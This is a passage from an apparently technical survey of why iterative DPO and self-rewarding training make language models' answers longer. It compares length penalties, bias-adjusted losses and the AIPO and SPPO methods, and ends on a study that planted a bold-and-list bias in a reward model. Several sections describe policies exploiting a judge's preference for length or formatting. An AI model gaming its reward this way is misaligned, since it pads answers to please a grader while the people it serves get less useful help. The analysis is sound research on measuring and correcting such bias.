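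Growth also slowed in the third round. The reciprocals of the four lengths, again calculated from the published figures, fall by 0.12, 0.11 and then 0.06 per thousand characters. The first two drops fit the toy model about as well as those of Yuan and colleagues, but the third is about half the size the model predicts. So the near match in the Llama 2 experiment is weak evidence of what a third round there would have done.

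The weaker model's answers grew by only 24%, perhaps because its judge was too poor to push the policy consistently in any direction. On RewardBench, a public test of whether judges pick the better of two answers, it was right only about 50% of the time, against 60% for the instruction-tuned model. This explanation is only a guess, because a judge that can't recognise quality can still favour longer answers.

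Longer answers can reflect real improvement, though, and another of Zhou and colleagues' results is an argument for the Llama 2 policy. Their method trains on a pair only when two kinds of judgment by the same model agree, and it adds a small length penalty in later rounds. With this method, the weaker model's answers doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. A model whose answers start at under 1,000 characters may have room for much more useful content. M1 started at 1,092, so its growth to 1,552 could have been mostly useful content. The jump to 2,552 looks more doubtful because it made the answers much longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

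### When a third round makes things worse

Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of training on two policies, based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, that had already been through one round of DPO on a public dataset. With their length-corrected method, DICE, the length-controlled win rate rose in the second round and fell in the third, from 20.7% to 14.0% for the Mistral policy and from 27.6% to 20.6% for the Llama policy. When the policies graded their own answers with the rubric instead, the Llama policy's win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9%, while the Mistral policy's had been declining slowly since its first round.

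This is a different failure from the one Zhou and colleagues found, because the answers were getting worse in some way other than length. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the raw win rate kept rising as the length-controlled one fell, as happens when answers are padded and the judge prefers longer ones. In Chen and colleagues' third round, the raw win rate fell too, in all four cases, so the judge preferred the second round's answers even before any correction for length. DICE fell furthest, although it was the method that balanced its pairs for length.

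Chen and colleagues call this a known problem and cite Yuan and colleagues, whose model they say improved only up to the third iteration. But Yuan and colleagues stopped there, so their experiment can't show whether another round would have made the model worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the problem in their own experiments came from using the same prompts in every round, but they didn't test this. The AIPO experiments point to another possible cause, which is that the two answers in a pair become more alike as rounds go on.

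The choice of reference model may matter as well. In *TPMM-DPO*, plain iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1 nano in its second round, then dropped to 23.4% in its third. Using an average of the models from earlier rounds as the reference raised the third-round rate to 31.6%, and weighting that average with learned weights raised it to 38.8%. An averaged reference still pulls the new model somewhat towards the earlier ones.

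Other runs completed a third round without a decline. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model trained on its own grades kept improving for four rounds. The paper attributes the growth in length to the judge's bias and adds a length control, which held answers near 2,000 characters. Tsai and colleagues used a judge much stronger than the policy, and the policy's answers grew only from 3,281 to 3,786 characters over three rounds.

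## A length penalty in the training loss: iterative length-regularized DPO

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds without a length penalty, and its answers to AlpacaEval's prompts grew to about 5,600 characters, or close to 1,000 words. GPT-4 Preview, the benchmark's baseline, averages about 2,000 characters. They then repeated the run with a length penalty in the DPO loss, a method they call iterative length-regularized DPO. The answers stayed at GPT-4 Preview's length, and the length-controlled win rate was five points higher. The penalty is the same for every extra token, useful or not, so it can also prevent growth that people would want.

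The starting model was OpenChat-3.5, and the prompts came from Nectar. From the second round on, the reward model Starling-RM-34B labelled the policy's own answers. The reward model stayed the same throughout while the reference model changed each round, so a steady preference for length could accumulate.

### The extra term in the loss

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, had derived the penalty a few months earlier for a single round of training. Their version is known as R-DPO. They took the objective behind DPO and subtracted $\alpha$ from the reward for each token of the answer. The ideal policy then becomes

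$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Solving for the reward moves the length term to the other side, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right].$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary DPO loss, and $\rho$ is the same ratio of probabilities as there.

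The plus sign on the length term discourages length because it counts part of a longer chosen answer's margin over the rejected one in advance, which leaves less for the policy to learn. At the start of a round the policy and the reference model are identical, so the first part of the bracket is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With $\alpha = 0.02$, if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the bracket equals 2 and the weight drops to $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. Park and colleagues compare this to giving each pair its own learning rate.

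The penalty leaves every preference label unchanged, so training still raises the probability of a long winner, but less strongly. Subtracting a penalty from the reward, as Dong and colleagues did, can instead turn a long winner into a loser. With the penalty in the loss, the effect on average length depends on how often the longer answer wins. For pairs 100 tokens apart and $\alpha = 0.02$, the pulls towards longer and shorter answers roughly cancel at the start of a round if the longer one wins 88% of the time. A judge that picks the longer answer 95% of the time would still lengthen the policy's answers, and one that picks it 70% of the time would shorten them.

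So choosing $\alpha$ amounts to guessing how biased the judge is, and the assumed bias grows with the gap in length. An $\alpha$ of 0.02 cancels a 73% preference when the answers are 50 tokens apart and a 98% preference when they are 200 apart.

### What the penalty did in a single round

Park and colleagues tested the loss on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using one dataset of dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. In both, the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 for dialogues and 38 against 35 for summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data.

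In the dialogue task, most of that growth came early. Within the first tenth of an epoch, answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, had peaked. With the penalty, length hardly changed at first and the win rate kept rising through both epochs. The final model beat the unpenalized one with answers almost half as long, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Park and colleagues think that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn anything subtler.

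The gain was less clear across their other runs. At the same $\beta$, the penalty raised win rates slightly on dialogue and lowered them slightly on summaries, and both changes could be due to chance. The advantage was clear between runs whose answers ended up similar in length. Raising $\beta$ shortens answers by keeping the policy close to the reference model in every respect. Keeping $\beta$ small and penalizing length alone beat that approach by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

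To find out why such a small preference in the data doubled the length, Park and colleagues looked at the reward implied by the trained policy, $\beta \log \rho$. On answers from the dataset, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers the policy wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. The policy had learned a preference that showed up only on answers longer than those it had trained on, where there were no training pairs to correct it.

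Sampling new answers in each round should help with this, because it adds answers of the policy's current lengths to the training data. But it helps only if the judge scores answers of those lengths reliably. A reward model biased toward long answers would reinforce the policy's error.

### Three rounds with the penalty

Liu and colleagues left the penalty off in the first round because that round's pairs, Nectar's two top-ranked answers to each prompt, came from other models. The feedback loop begins only when the policy trains on its own answers, so they applied the penalty in rounds two and three.

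| | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 (no penalty yet) | 2,058 | 29.4% |
| After round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 42.1% |
| After round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5% |
| After round 3, never penalized | about 5,600 | 45.5% |

The penalized policy improved in every round without its responses getting longer, unlike several of the runs without a length term. For example, the plain iterative DPO policy in *TPMM-DPO* got worse in the third round.

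The unpenalized policy won on the raw score, with 57.6% against 50.3%. After the correction for length the order reverses, at 45.5% against 50.5%. The second comparison is the better guide, partly because the correction had almost nothing to do for the penalized policy, whose answers were on average four characters shorter than GPT-4 Preview's. The correction can flatter a policy whose answers are all very long, as the unpenalized one's were, so the true difference may be larger than five points. These are single runs, though, and the sampling error of a win rate over 805 instructions can reach 1.8 points. (One sentence in the paper gives a length-controlled win rate of 12%. That conflicts with the paper's own results and probably refers to the 12-point gap between 57.6% and 45.5%.)

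A steady length does not prove that the penalty removed only the bias. In the formula for the growth in mean length, one term came from better answers being longer and the other from the judge's bonus per token, $c$. The penalty replaces $c$ with $c - \alpha$. If better answers tend to be longer, $\alpha$ must exceed $c$ for length to stay constant, so the penalty cancels the growth from better content as well as the growth from bias. That may be no loss for AlpacaEval's mostly simple questions.

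Because the reference model is reset each round, an error in $\alpha$ accumulates over rounds, just as the judge's bias does. A penalty that is slightly too weak only slows the growth, while one that is slightly too strong shortens the answers again every round. Liu and colleagues saw neither effect, but they ran only two penalized rounds. Length may have stayed stable because the judge's preference for longer answers weakens as answers grow. A two-sentence answer gains more from another paragraph than a two-page answer does, so length could settle where the gain from an extra token roughly equals the penalty for it.

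The same term reduced length much less in another experiment. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied R-DPO over four rounds with a coefficient of 0.01, the better of two values tested in the first round. Average length fell from 1,709 to 1,613, which the paper calls too limited to resolve the length bias. A value of $\alpha$ that works with one judge and dataset may not work with another.

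### Worse results on other tests

Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 73.7% to 65.8% over the rounds. The length penalty may not be the cause, since the Llama 2 policy that Yuan and colleagues trained on its own grades lost 2.6 points on the same test over two rounds without one. A flat per-token penalty could still harm maths accuracy, because it penalizes the steps of a worked solution as much as padding.

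On Arena-Hard, which has more demanding prompts, the policy trained with one round of DPO scored 22.1, while the iterative versions scored 18.1 with the penalty and 20.7 without it. The extra rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 29.4% to 50.5% but left the policy slightly worse on these harder questions. The paper's subtitle describes improving 7B models "to GPT-4 Level", which holds on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard, where matching even an early GPT-4 would take a score of 50.

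The three scores are close together, so I would not put much weight on their order, but they make it hard to believe that the policy's general ability rose anywhere near as much as its AlpacaEval score.

### Whether a fixed penalty removes too much

DPO still lengthens answers in newer systems. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company built its own model, reports that DPO raised the mean answer length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers later turned to a length penalty in the reward. It is still unclear whether a penalty in the loss with a single coefficient can remove length bias without removing something else.

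Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared answers, four people to each pair. In 59% of the judgments, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer answer won 73% of those. They trained two models for one round each, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with three random seeds for each method.

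At $\alpha = 0.02$, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as R-DPO's published setting, the penalty badly degraded the smaller model. Its answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the fine-tuned model's. The reward implied by this policy disagreed with the human choice on 71% of the pairs with unequal lengths, close to the 73% that would result from always picking the shorter answer.

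This follows from the arithmetic of the loss. If one answer has 250 tokens and the other 375, an $\alpha$ of 0.02 cancels a 92% preference for the longer one. In MultiPref, people picked the longer answer 73% of the time, so the penalty was too large and training taught the policy to prefer short answers. Ferrara and colleagues therefore used 0.005 for their main comparison. That value cancels a 73% preference when the answers differ by 200 tokens, and is too large when they differ by more.

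The collapsed policy also used Markdown in 70% of its answers, after adjusting for length, against 62% for ordinary DPO. People in MultiPref favored formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, so with length ruled out, the policy seems to have shifted towards formatting. The milder penalty did not clearly increase formatting.

### A correction that learns its own size

Ferrara and colleagues' alternative, bias-adjusted DPO or BA-DPO, keeps the idea of crediting length in advance but lets training set the amount. The loss is

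$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} + \theta\, d\right)\right].$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the chosen answer is the long one of an unequal pair, $-1$ if it is the short one, and 0 if the two are of similar length. $\theta$ starts at zero, and training adjusts it alongside the policy. It rises when long answers win more often than the bracketed term predicts and falls when they win less often, settling where the predictions match the votes.

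At the smaller model's final value of about 0.8, a pair would start a round with a weight of 0.31 if the long answer won and 0.69 if the short answer won. Pairs with answers of similar length keep the ordinary weight of 0.5, and the policy learns about quality from them. The correction stays gentle because it doesn't grow with the length gap, so an answer five times as long is treated the same as one 1.5 times as long, and because it adapts to the people who did the labelling.

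$\theta$ can't distinguish a bias toward long answers from a preference for them because they are better. Adding a constant to the reward of every long answer and subtracting the same constant from $\theta$ leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes don't determine how to split the preference for length between the reward and $\theta$. In practice the split depends on the learning rates. In the smaller model $\theta$ has a learning rate of 0.01 and the policy has one of 0.0000005, so $\theta$ absorbs the preference for length before the policy can. Starting $\theta$ at 0.99 instead of zero led to an almost identical policy. The data determine the size of the correction, but whoever chooses length as the trait to correct decides to treat the preference as bias.

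Ferrara and colleagues also tried adding an individual bias for each of the 227 people to the shared one. This made little difference to the policy, which has no information about who cast each vote.

The comparison also includes SamPO, a method from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). It starts from the observation that DPO scores an answer by adding up one term per token, so a longer answer contributes more terms. SamPO drops some of the longer answer's terms until both answers contribute equally many. (SimPO has a related fix, which averages over tokens.)

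| | Qwen 0.5B: tokens | DPO's increase removed | Accuracy gap (points) | Llama 8B: tokens | DPO's increase removed | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reference | 289 | – | – | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 12.6 | 378 | 0% | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one shared $\theta$ | 341 | 45% | 1.9 | 344 | 50% | 3.4 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | 77% | −4.0 | 317 | 89% | −3.8 |
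| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 8.8 | 383 | −7% | 6.1 |

The accuracy gap measures how much better the policy's implied reward predicts people's choices on unequal pairs than on pairs of similar length. A policy that has learned the preference for length does better on unequal pairs, as DPO did. R-DPO's gap is negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a slight preference for the shorter answer. This is plausible, because in an earlier run with the smaller model, R-DPO at this setting predicted 47% of the choices on unequal pairs correctly, slightly below chance.

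SamPO produced longer answers than DPO. This fits the diagnosis that the lengthening on MultiPref comes mostly from people's votes, because SamPO balances the number of terms but doesn't change which answer won.

BA-DPO's gap is closest to zero, but zero may not be the right target. Answers that differ a lot in length probably differ more in quality too, so even an unbiased policy with good judgment might find those pairs easier to predict. R-DPO's negative gap is therefore stronger evidence of overcorrection than BA-DPO's near-zero gap is of a correct adjustment. Ferrara and colleagues also had a separate reward model grade the answers, but its scores don't settle the matter because, for the 8-billion-parameter models, they rose with average length, from the reference up to SamPO.

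The policies had also learned little about quality, so any correction had little to preserve. After ordinary DPO, the smaller model's implied reward matched people's choices on only 52% of pairs of similar length.

BA-DPO kept about half of DPO's extra length. Some of it may be useful content, and some may come from the 41% of judgments where the answers were too close in length for the correction to apply, so the policy could still learn to prefer slightly longer answers. The 512-token cap on test answers may also have hidden some of the growth in length, especially for SamPO.

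These results come from a single round of training on a fixed set of human votes, so they don't show how BA-DPO would behave in the setting Liu and colleagues studied, where each round would begin from a reference model whose answers had already grown longer. After one round of BA-DPO, answers were 34 to 53 tokens longer than the reference model's. Because the method aims to keep the reference model's habits, nothing in the second round would undo that growth. An adjustable $\theta$ could in principle adapt to a judge whose preference for length changes as answers get longer, which a fixed $\alpha$ can't do.

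## Training on near-identical answers: the AIPO experiments

A length penalty makes sense if answers grow because the judge favours long ones. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether the DPO loss also contributes to the growth. They suspected that it works poorly on pairs in which the policy wrote both answers, because two answers from one model are often nearly the same. From the second round on, iterative DPO usually trains almost entirely on such pairs, so if they are right, answers would keep getting longer even with a judge that had no preference for length.

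### The same judge, but longer answers

The AIPO experiments started from the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answered about 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 scored the answers. The researchers trained with DPO for one round on 60,000 pairs and changed one part of the setup at a time. The judge was PairRM, a small 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two answers to the same prompt.

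| Source of the pairs | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by GPT-4 | 1,664 | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Other models' answers, ranked by PairRM | 1,623 | 16.4% | 20.8% |
| The policy's own answers, ranked by PairRM | 2,198 | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| Its own answers to prompts it also wrote, ranked by PairRM | 2,130 | 28.2% | 26.0% |

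Changing the answers raised the average length by 35%, while changing the judge made almost no difference. The untrained model averages 1,676 characters on the same benchmark, so a round of training on other models' answers had left length nearly unchanged.

This doesn't rule out the judge as a cause, though. The higher win rates suggest that the policy can learn more from answers it might write itself, and it may also learn PairRM's preferences about length from them. Snorkel AI, which trained its own Mistral model on PairRM's rankings, noted that PairRM might share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers. Such a bias could have a large effect when the pairs are close to the policy's own writing, even if it has no effect when they are far from it.

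### Why similar pairs might cause trouble

Shen and colleagues measured how similar the two answers in each pair were, using a separate model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.64 for other models' answers and 0.86 for the policy's own. They also computed the log probability of each answer under the untrained model. Its own answers averaged −107.8 when chosen and −110.4 when rejected. Both are about −0.27 per token, or a probability of about 76% for a typical token. Other models' answers averaged −361.5 when chosen and −461.1 when rejected.

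The AIPO paper hypothesizes that a judge can't reliably rank two nearly identical answers, so many labels are close to arbitrary. DPO pushes the two answers apart anyway, and the paper suggests that the resulting updates are too large and teach the policy to write longer, less informative answers.

There is good evidence for the first step. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM often confidently predicts that one answer will win even when the similarity of the two exceeds 0.9.

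The second step doesn't fully explain the growth in length, because arbitrary labels should favour the shorter answer as often as the longer one. One possible cause is again the judge, whose slight preference for length would decide close calls. In that case, similar pairs amplify the judge's bias, and the loss isn't an independent cause.

The other candidate is likelihood displacement. DPO rewards the policy for widening the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected answers, and it can do so while making both less likely. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), this often happens when the two answers are similar, and the policy then favours other answers. If those are longer, length grows without any bias in the labels. But Shen and colleagues may not have measured the kind of similarity that matters. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces displacement to similarity in the policy's own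 internal representations and finds that edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, doesn't predict it in general. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that studies attributing displacement to similar pairs have used different measures of similarity.

Dividing each published total log probability by its per-token average gives a rough answer length. For other models' answers, this is about 320 tokens for the chosen answer and 240 for the rejected one. For the policy's own answers, it is about 400 tokens for both. Training on the first set left the policy's answer length unchanged, even though the chosen answers were much longer, while training on the second made its answers a third longer. You'd expect this if the growth didn't come from the labels. Shen and colleagues don't make this calculation, and dividing one average by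 another can mislead, so it would be worth repeating with the actual lengths.

Two direct tests would be easy to run. One is to train on the policy's own answers with labels balanced for length, as Singhal and colleagues did with Stack. If answers still got longer, the judge couldn't be the cause. The other is to form a set of high-similarity pairs and a set of low-similarity pairs from a single pool of the policy's answers, keep the average length gap the same in both sets, and compare the resulting policies.

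Shen and colleagues did neither, but they compared three judges on the policy's own answers. They don't give the lengths for that comparison, but these can be partly inferred from the win rates, because the raw rate tends to exceed the length-controlled one when answers are longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. The raw rate was higher with PairRM as judge (25% against 23.9%) and lower with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger language model prompted to grade answers (19.6% against 20.5%). The policy trained on Mixtral's labels therefore probably wrote shorter answers than the one trained on PairRM's, although the loss was the same. This suggests that the judge affects length, even if the loss does too.

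### A loss that uses the reference model's own ranking

Shen and colleagues' remedy is a change to the DPO loss. It starts from the same loss with its terms rearranged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}})\big)\right].$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the log probability that the policy gives the chosen answer minus the one it gives the rejected answer, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference for the reference model. So $s_{\text{ref}}$ is positive if the reference model was already more likely to write the chosen answer, and negative if it was less likely to. Shen and colleagues treat it as a measure of agreement between the reference model and the judge. They give it slightly more influence by multiplying it by $1 + \gamma$:

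$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\gamma)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big)\right].$$

At the start of a round, when $s_\theta = s_{\text{ref}}$, DPO's uniform weight of 0.5 becomes $\sigma(\beta\gamma\, s_{\text{ref}})$, which is above 0.5 when the reference model and the judge agree and below 0.5 when they don't. If the judge's choice between two similar answers is arbitrary, it will often contradict the reference model, and those pairs get less weight than they would under DPO.

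The same term favours short answers. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers are usually less likely. When the chosen answer is the shorter one, $s_{\text{ref}}$ therefore tends to be positive and the pair gets more weight. The effect is weak. The researchers used $\beta = 0.1$, and $\gamma = 0.05$ is in the middle of the range they tried. With these values and a log-probability of −0.27 per token, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens shorter gets a weight of about 0.53, and one that is 100 tokens longer gets 0.47. This is equivalent to a length penalty of about 0.0014 per token, compared with the 0.02 that Ferrara and colleagues found far too strong.

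Shen and colleagues argue that their term is more than a length penalty. An answer's length correlates with its log probability at −0.69, but the length gap within a pair correlates with $s_{\text{ref}}$ at only −0.47. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the length gap explains about a fifth of the variation in $s_{\text{ref}}$. The rest depends on how predictable the wording of each answer is.

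That could have a cost. Solving the new loss for the ideal policy, in the same way as for DPO, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\gamma}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Raising the reference model's probabilities to a power above one makes its likely answers even more likely. Because the reference changes every round, the exponents multiply, and after five rounds at $\gamma = 0.05$ the original model's probabilities are raised to a power of about 1.28. In theory, this should make the policy's answers more predictable and more similar, and Shen and colleagues blame this similarity for the trouble. They measured similarity only for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training has this effect.

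In practice, training with $\mathcal{L}_\gamma$ lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the researchers added a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\gamma} - \lambda\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right].$$

Dividing by the length $|y_w|$ prevents long answers from dominating this term. Adding the term to ordinary DPO made little difference, but adding it to $\mathcal{L}_\gamma$ clearly improved win rates at a given answer length. The complete method is called agreement-aware iterative preference optimization (AIPO).

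### Answer length over rounds with different losses

In the experiments over several rounds, the policy wrote new prompts and several answers to each. The answers PairRM ranked highest and lowest became the preference pair. With the total amount of data fixed, many small rounds gave better results than a few large ones, and the researchers settled on 20,000 pairs per round. Quality improved over the rounds, but the answers also tended to get longer.

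The AIPO experiments compared the losses on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, after tuning the settings for each. SimPO's win rates rose quickly, but its answers became much longer than those of any other method. That is surprising because SimPO, which drops the reference model, divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens to guard against length. *SimPO* (2024) reports that this division prevents the policy from exploiting length, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, describes it as a direct solution to DPO's verbosity.

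Shen and colleagues conclude only that dividing by length isn't enough when the policy trains on its own answers. One possible reason is that the division also removes a restraint on length, since a total log probability falls with every additional token, while an average doesn't fall if the added sentences are as predictable as the rest. But in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), SimPO produced shorter answers than DPO to Arena-Hard's prompts, averaging 796 tokens against 921 from one starting model and 505 against 533 from another.

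Drift also depended on the starting model. With ordinary DPO, stronger models generally drifted less, while two versions of Mistral 7B drifted badly. Shen and colleagues don't attribute this to strength alone, since they don't know how each model was pre-trained. Many studies of drift started from Mistral 7B, so their results may overstate how much other models would drift.

*S-SPPO* includes a cleaner comparison of losses, in which the starting model (Mistral 7B), the prompts and the judge (PairRM) stayed the same. One of the losses is Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPPO, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. DPO considers only the gap between $a = \beta \log \rho(y_w)$ and $b = \beta \log \rho(y_l)$, with $\rho$ as in the DPO loss. With a definite winner, SPPO's loss is

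$$\big(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + \big(b + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2.$$

Each answer has its own target, so the policy can't reduce the loss by making both much less likely. Once the policy reaches the targets, the loss no longer pushes it to change. If the judge gives a probability instead of a definite winner, the targets shrink towards zero as the comparison approaches a tie.

| Loss (average length in characters; start: 1,676) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length-controlled win rate after round 3 |
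|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 | 22.3% |
| Identity Preference Optimization (squared error on the gap) | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 | 28.5% |
| S-SPPO | 2,039 | 2,206 | 2,326 | 30.8% |

With the same judge, the loss can change the final length by about 600 characters, so Shen and colleagues are right that length doesn't depend only on the judge. But other settings matter about as much. Snorkel AI's model also went through three rounds of DPO with PairRM from the same starting model, and its answers averaged 2,736 characters, about 550 more than those of the DPO model in the table.

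The number of rounds may matter less than the amount of training. Response length reached 2,189 characters after the three DPO rounds in the table, which used about 20,000 prompts each. It reached 2,198 after Shen and colleagues' single round on 60,000 pairs of the policy's own answers. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the two groups may have used different settings.

S-SPPO also comes closest to testing the hypothesis that confident labels on near-identical answers cause the growth in length. It shrinks SPPO's targets in proportion to the similarity of the two answers, so a pair with a similarity of 0.86 keeps 14% of its margin. If the hypothesis were right, this should have shortened the answers, but they were slightly longer than SPPO's, at 2,326 characters against 2,163 for Mistral 7B and 2,287 against 2,066 for Llama 3 8B. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran their own evaluation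 of the SPPO models, the gaps narrowed to 32 and 159 characters. S-SPPO also pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart, and only win rates are available for the runs that separate the two changes, so the effect of the smaller targets on length can't be isolated. Still, the result counts against the hypothesis, at least for SPPO's loss.

Shen and colleagues compared their own method with SPPO on three starting models.

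| Starting model | SPPO: length | AIPO: length | SPPO: length-controlled win rate | AIPO: length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,163 | 2,423 | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,066 | 1,977 | 38.8% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,803 | 1,986 | 53.3% | 57.1% |

AIPO's answers were shorter on Llama 3 but 12% longer on Mistral 7B and 10% longer on Gemma 2. The researchers took these lengths from the round with the highest win rate on Arena-Hard, not from a fixed number of rounds, so the figures leave out any later growth.

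AIPO's lead in win rate is also uncertain. The SPPO figures for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 match the published ones, but when Chen, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the same two models, their length-controlled win rates rose to 34.9% and 44.8%. Shen and colleagues also describe their judge as GPT-4 Turbo. If both groups used the same version, AIPO's lead over SPPO on Llama 3 shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.4, and SPPO leads by 5.3 points on Mistral 7B.

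### Pairing answers from earlier and later models

Shen and colleagues measured similarity at one point in time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tracked it over four rounds in which a Llama 3.1 8B model judged its own answers with Yuan and colleagues' rubric. The gap between GPT-4o mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

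Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Shen and colleagues about how near-identical answers affect training. The update from one pair is the pair's weight times the difference between the direction that makes the chosen answer likelier and the direction that makes the rejected answer likelier. Wang and colleagues prove that this update shrinks towards zero as the answers converge, because the two directions converge too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that DPO lacks a learning signal when the two answers are nearly the same. The two views may be compatible. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to shift the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{20}$ before a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, however similar the answers are. If they differ in only a few sentences, the whole shift has to come from those sentences, so small updates could still add up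 to a large distortion.

To keep the chosen and rejected answers from becoming too similar, Wang and colleagues use the initial model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scores lower than the current model's worst. They then train a temporary model on those pairs and use its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. They train the current model on the updated pairs and discard the temporary one. Since each round needs two training runs, they compare two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

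| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding: average length | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |
| Self-rewarding: length-controlled win rate | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Temporal version: average length | 1,324 | 1,820 | 2,063 | – | – |
| Temporal version: length-controlled win rate | 8.7% | 20.5% | 27.9% | – | – |

Under ordinary self-rewarding, answers grew by 243 characters in the first round and by only 17 in the fourth, while the two answers in the training pairs became more alike. If training on similar answers drove the growth, it should have sped up. The temporal version kept the paired answers distinct, and its answers were longer after two rounds than the ordinary version's after four. Wang and colleagues list these lengths but don't discuss them.

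The method may build a preference for length into the training pairs. The rejected answer often comes from the initial model, which wrote the shortest answers, while the chosen answer comes from a later model whose answers are probably longer. The longer answer would therefore tend to win even if the judge ignored length. The large gain in length-controlled win rate suggests the answers also improved, but the gain depended on the judge. When AutoJ, a separate 13-billion-parameter model, was the judge, the raw win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% between the first and second rounds, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in their later rounds and suspected length bias.

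## Bold text and lists: a planted bias followed through three rounds

Formatting is easier to experiment on than length, because researchers can remove bold text from an answer without changing its words, but they can't lengthen an answer without adding something to it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took advantage of this in *From Lists to Emojis*, which first appeared in September 2024 and gained several experiments in a 2025 revision. They deliberately gave a reward model a preference for bold text and lists, then measured how much of that preference the policy picked up over three rounds of DPO.

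### Pairs that differ in one feature

The researchers first tested the preferences of existing judges. Seven small open models answered prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each feature, such as bold text, the researchers picked 200 answers that had it and made a copy of each without it. Ties counted as half a win, so a judge that ignored the feature would score 50%.

| How often the judge preferred the version with the feature (%) | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure, here are" |
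|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
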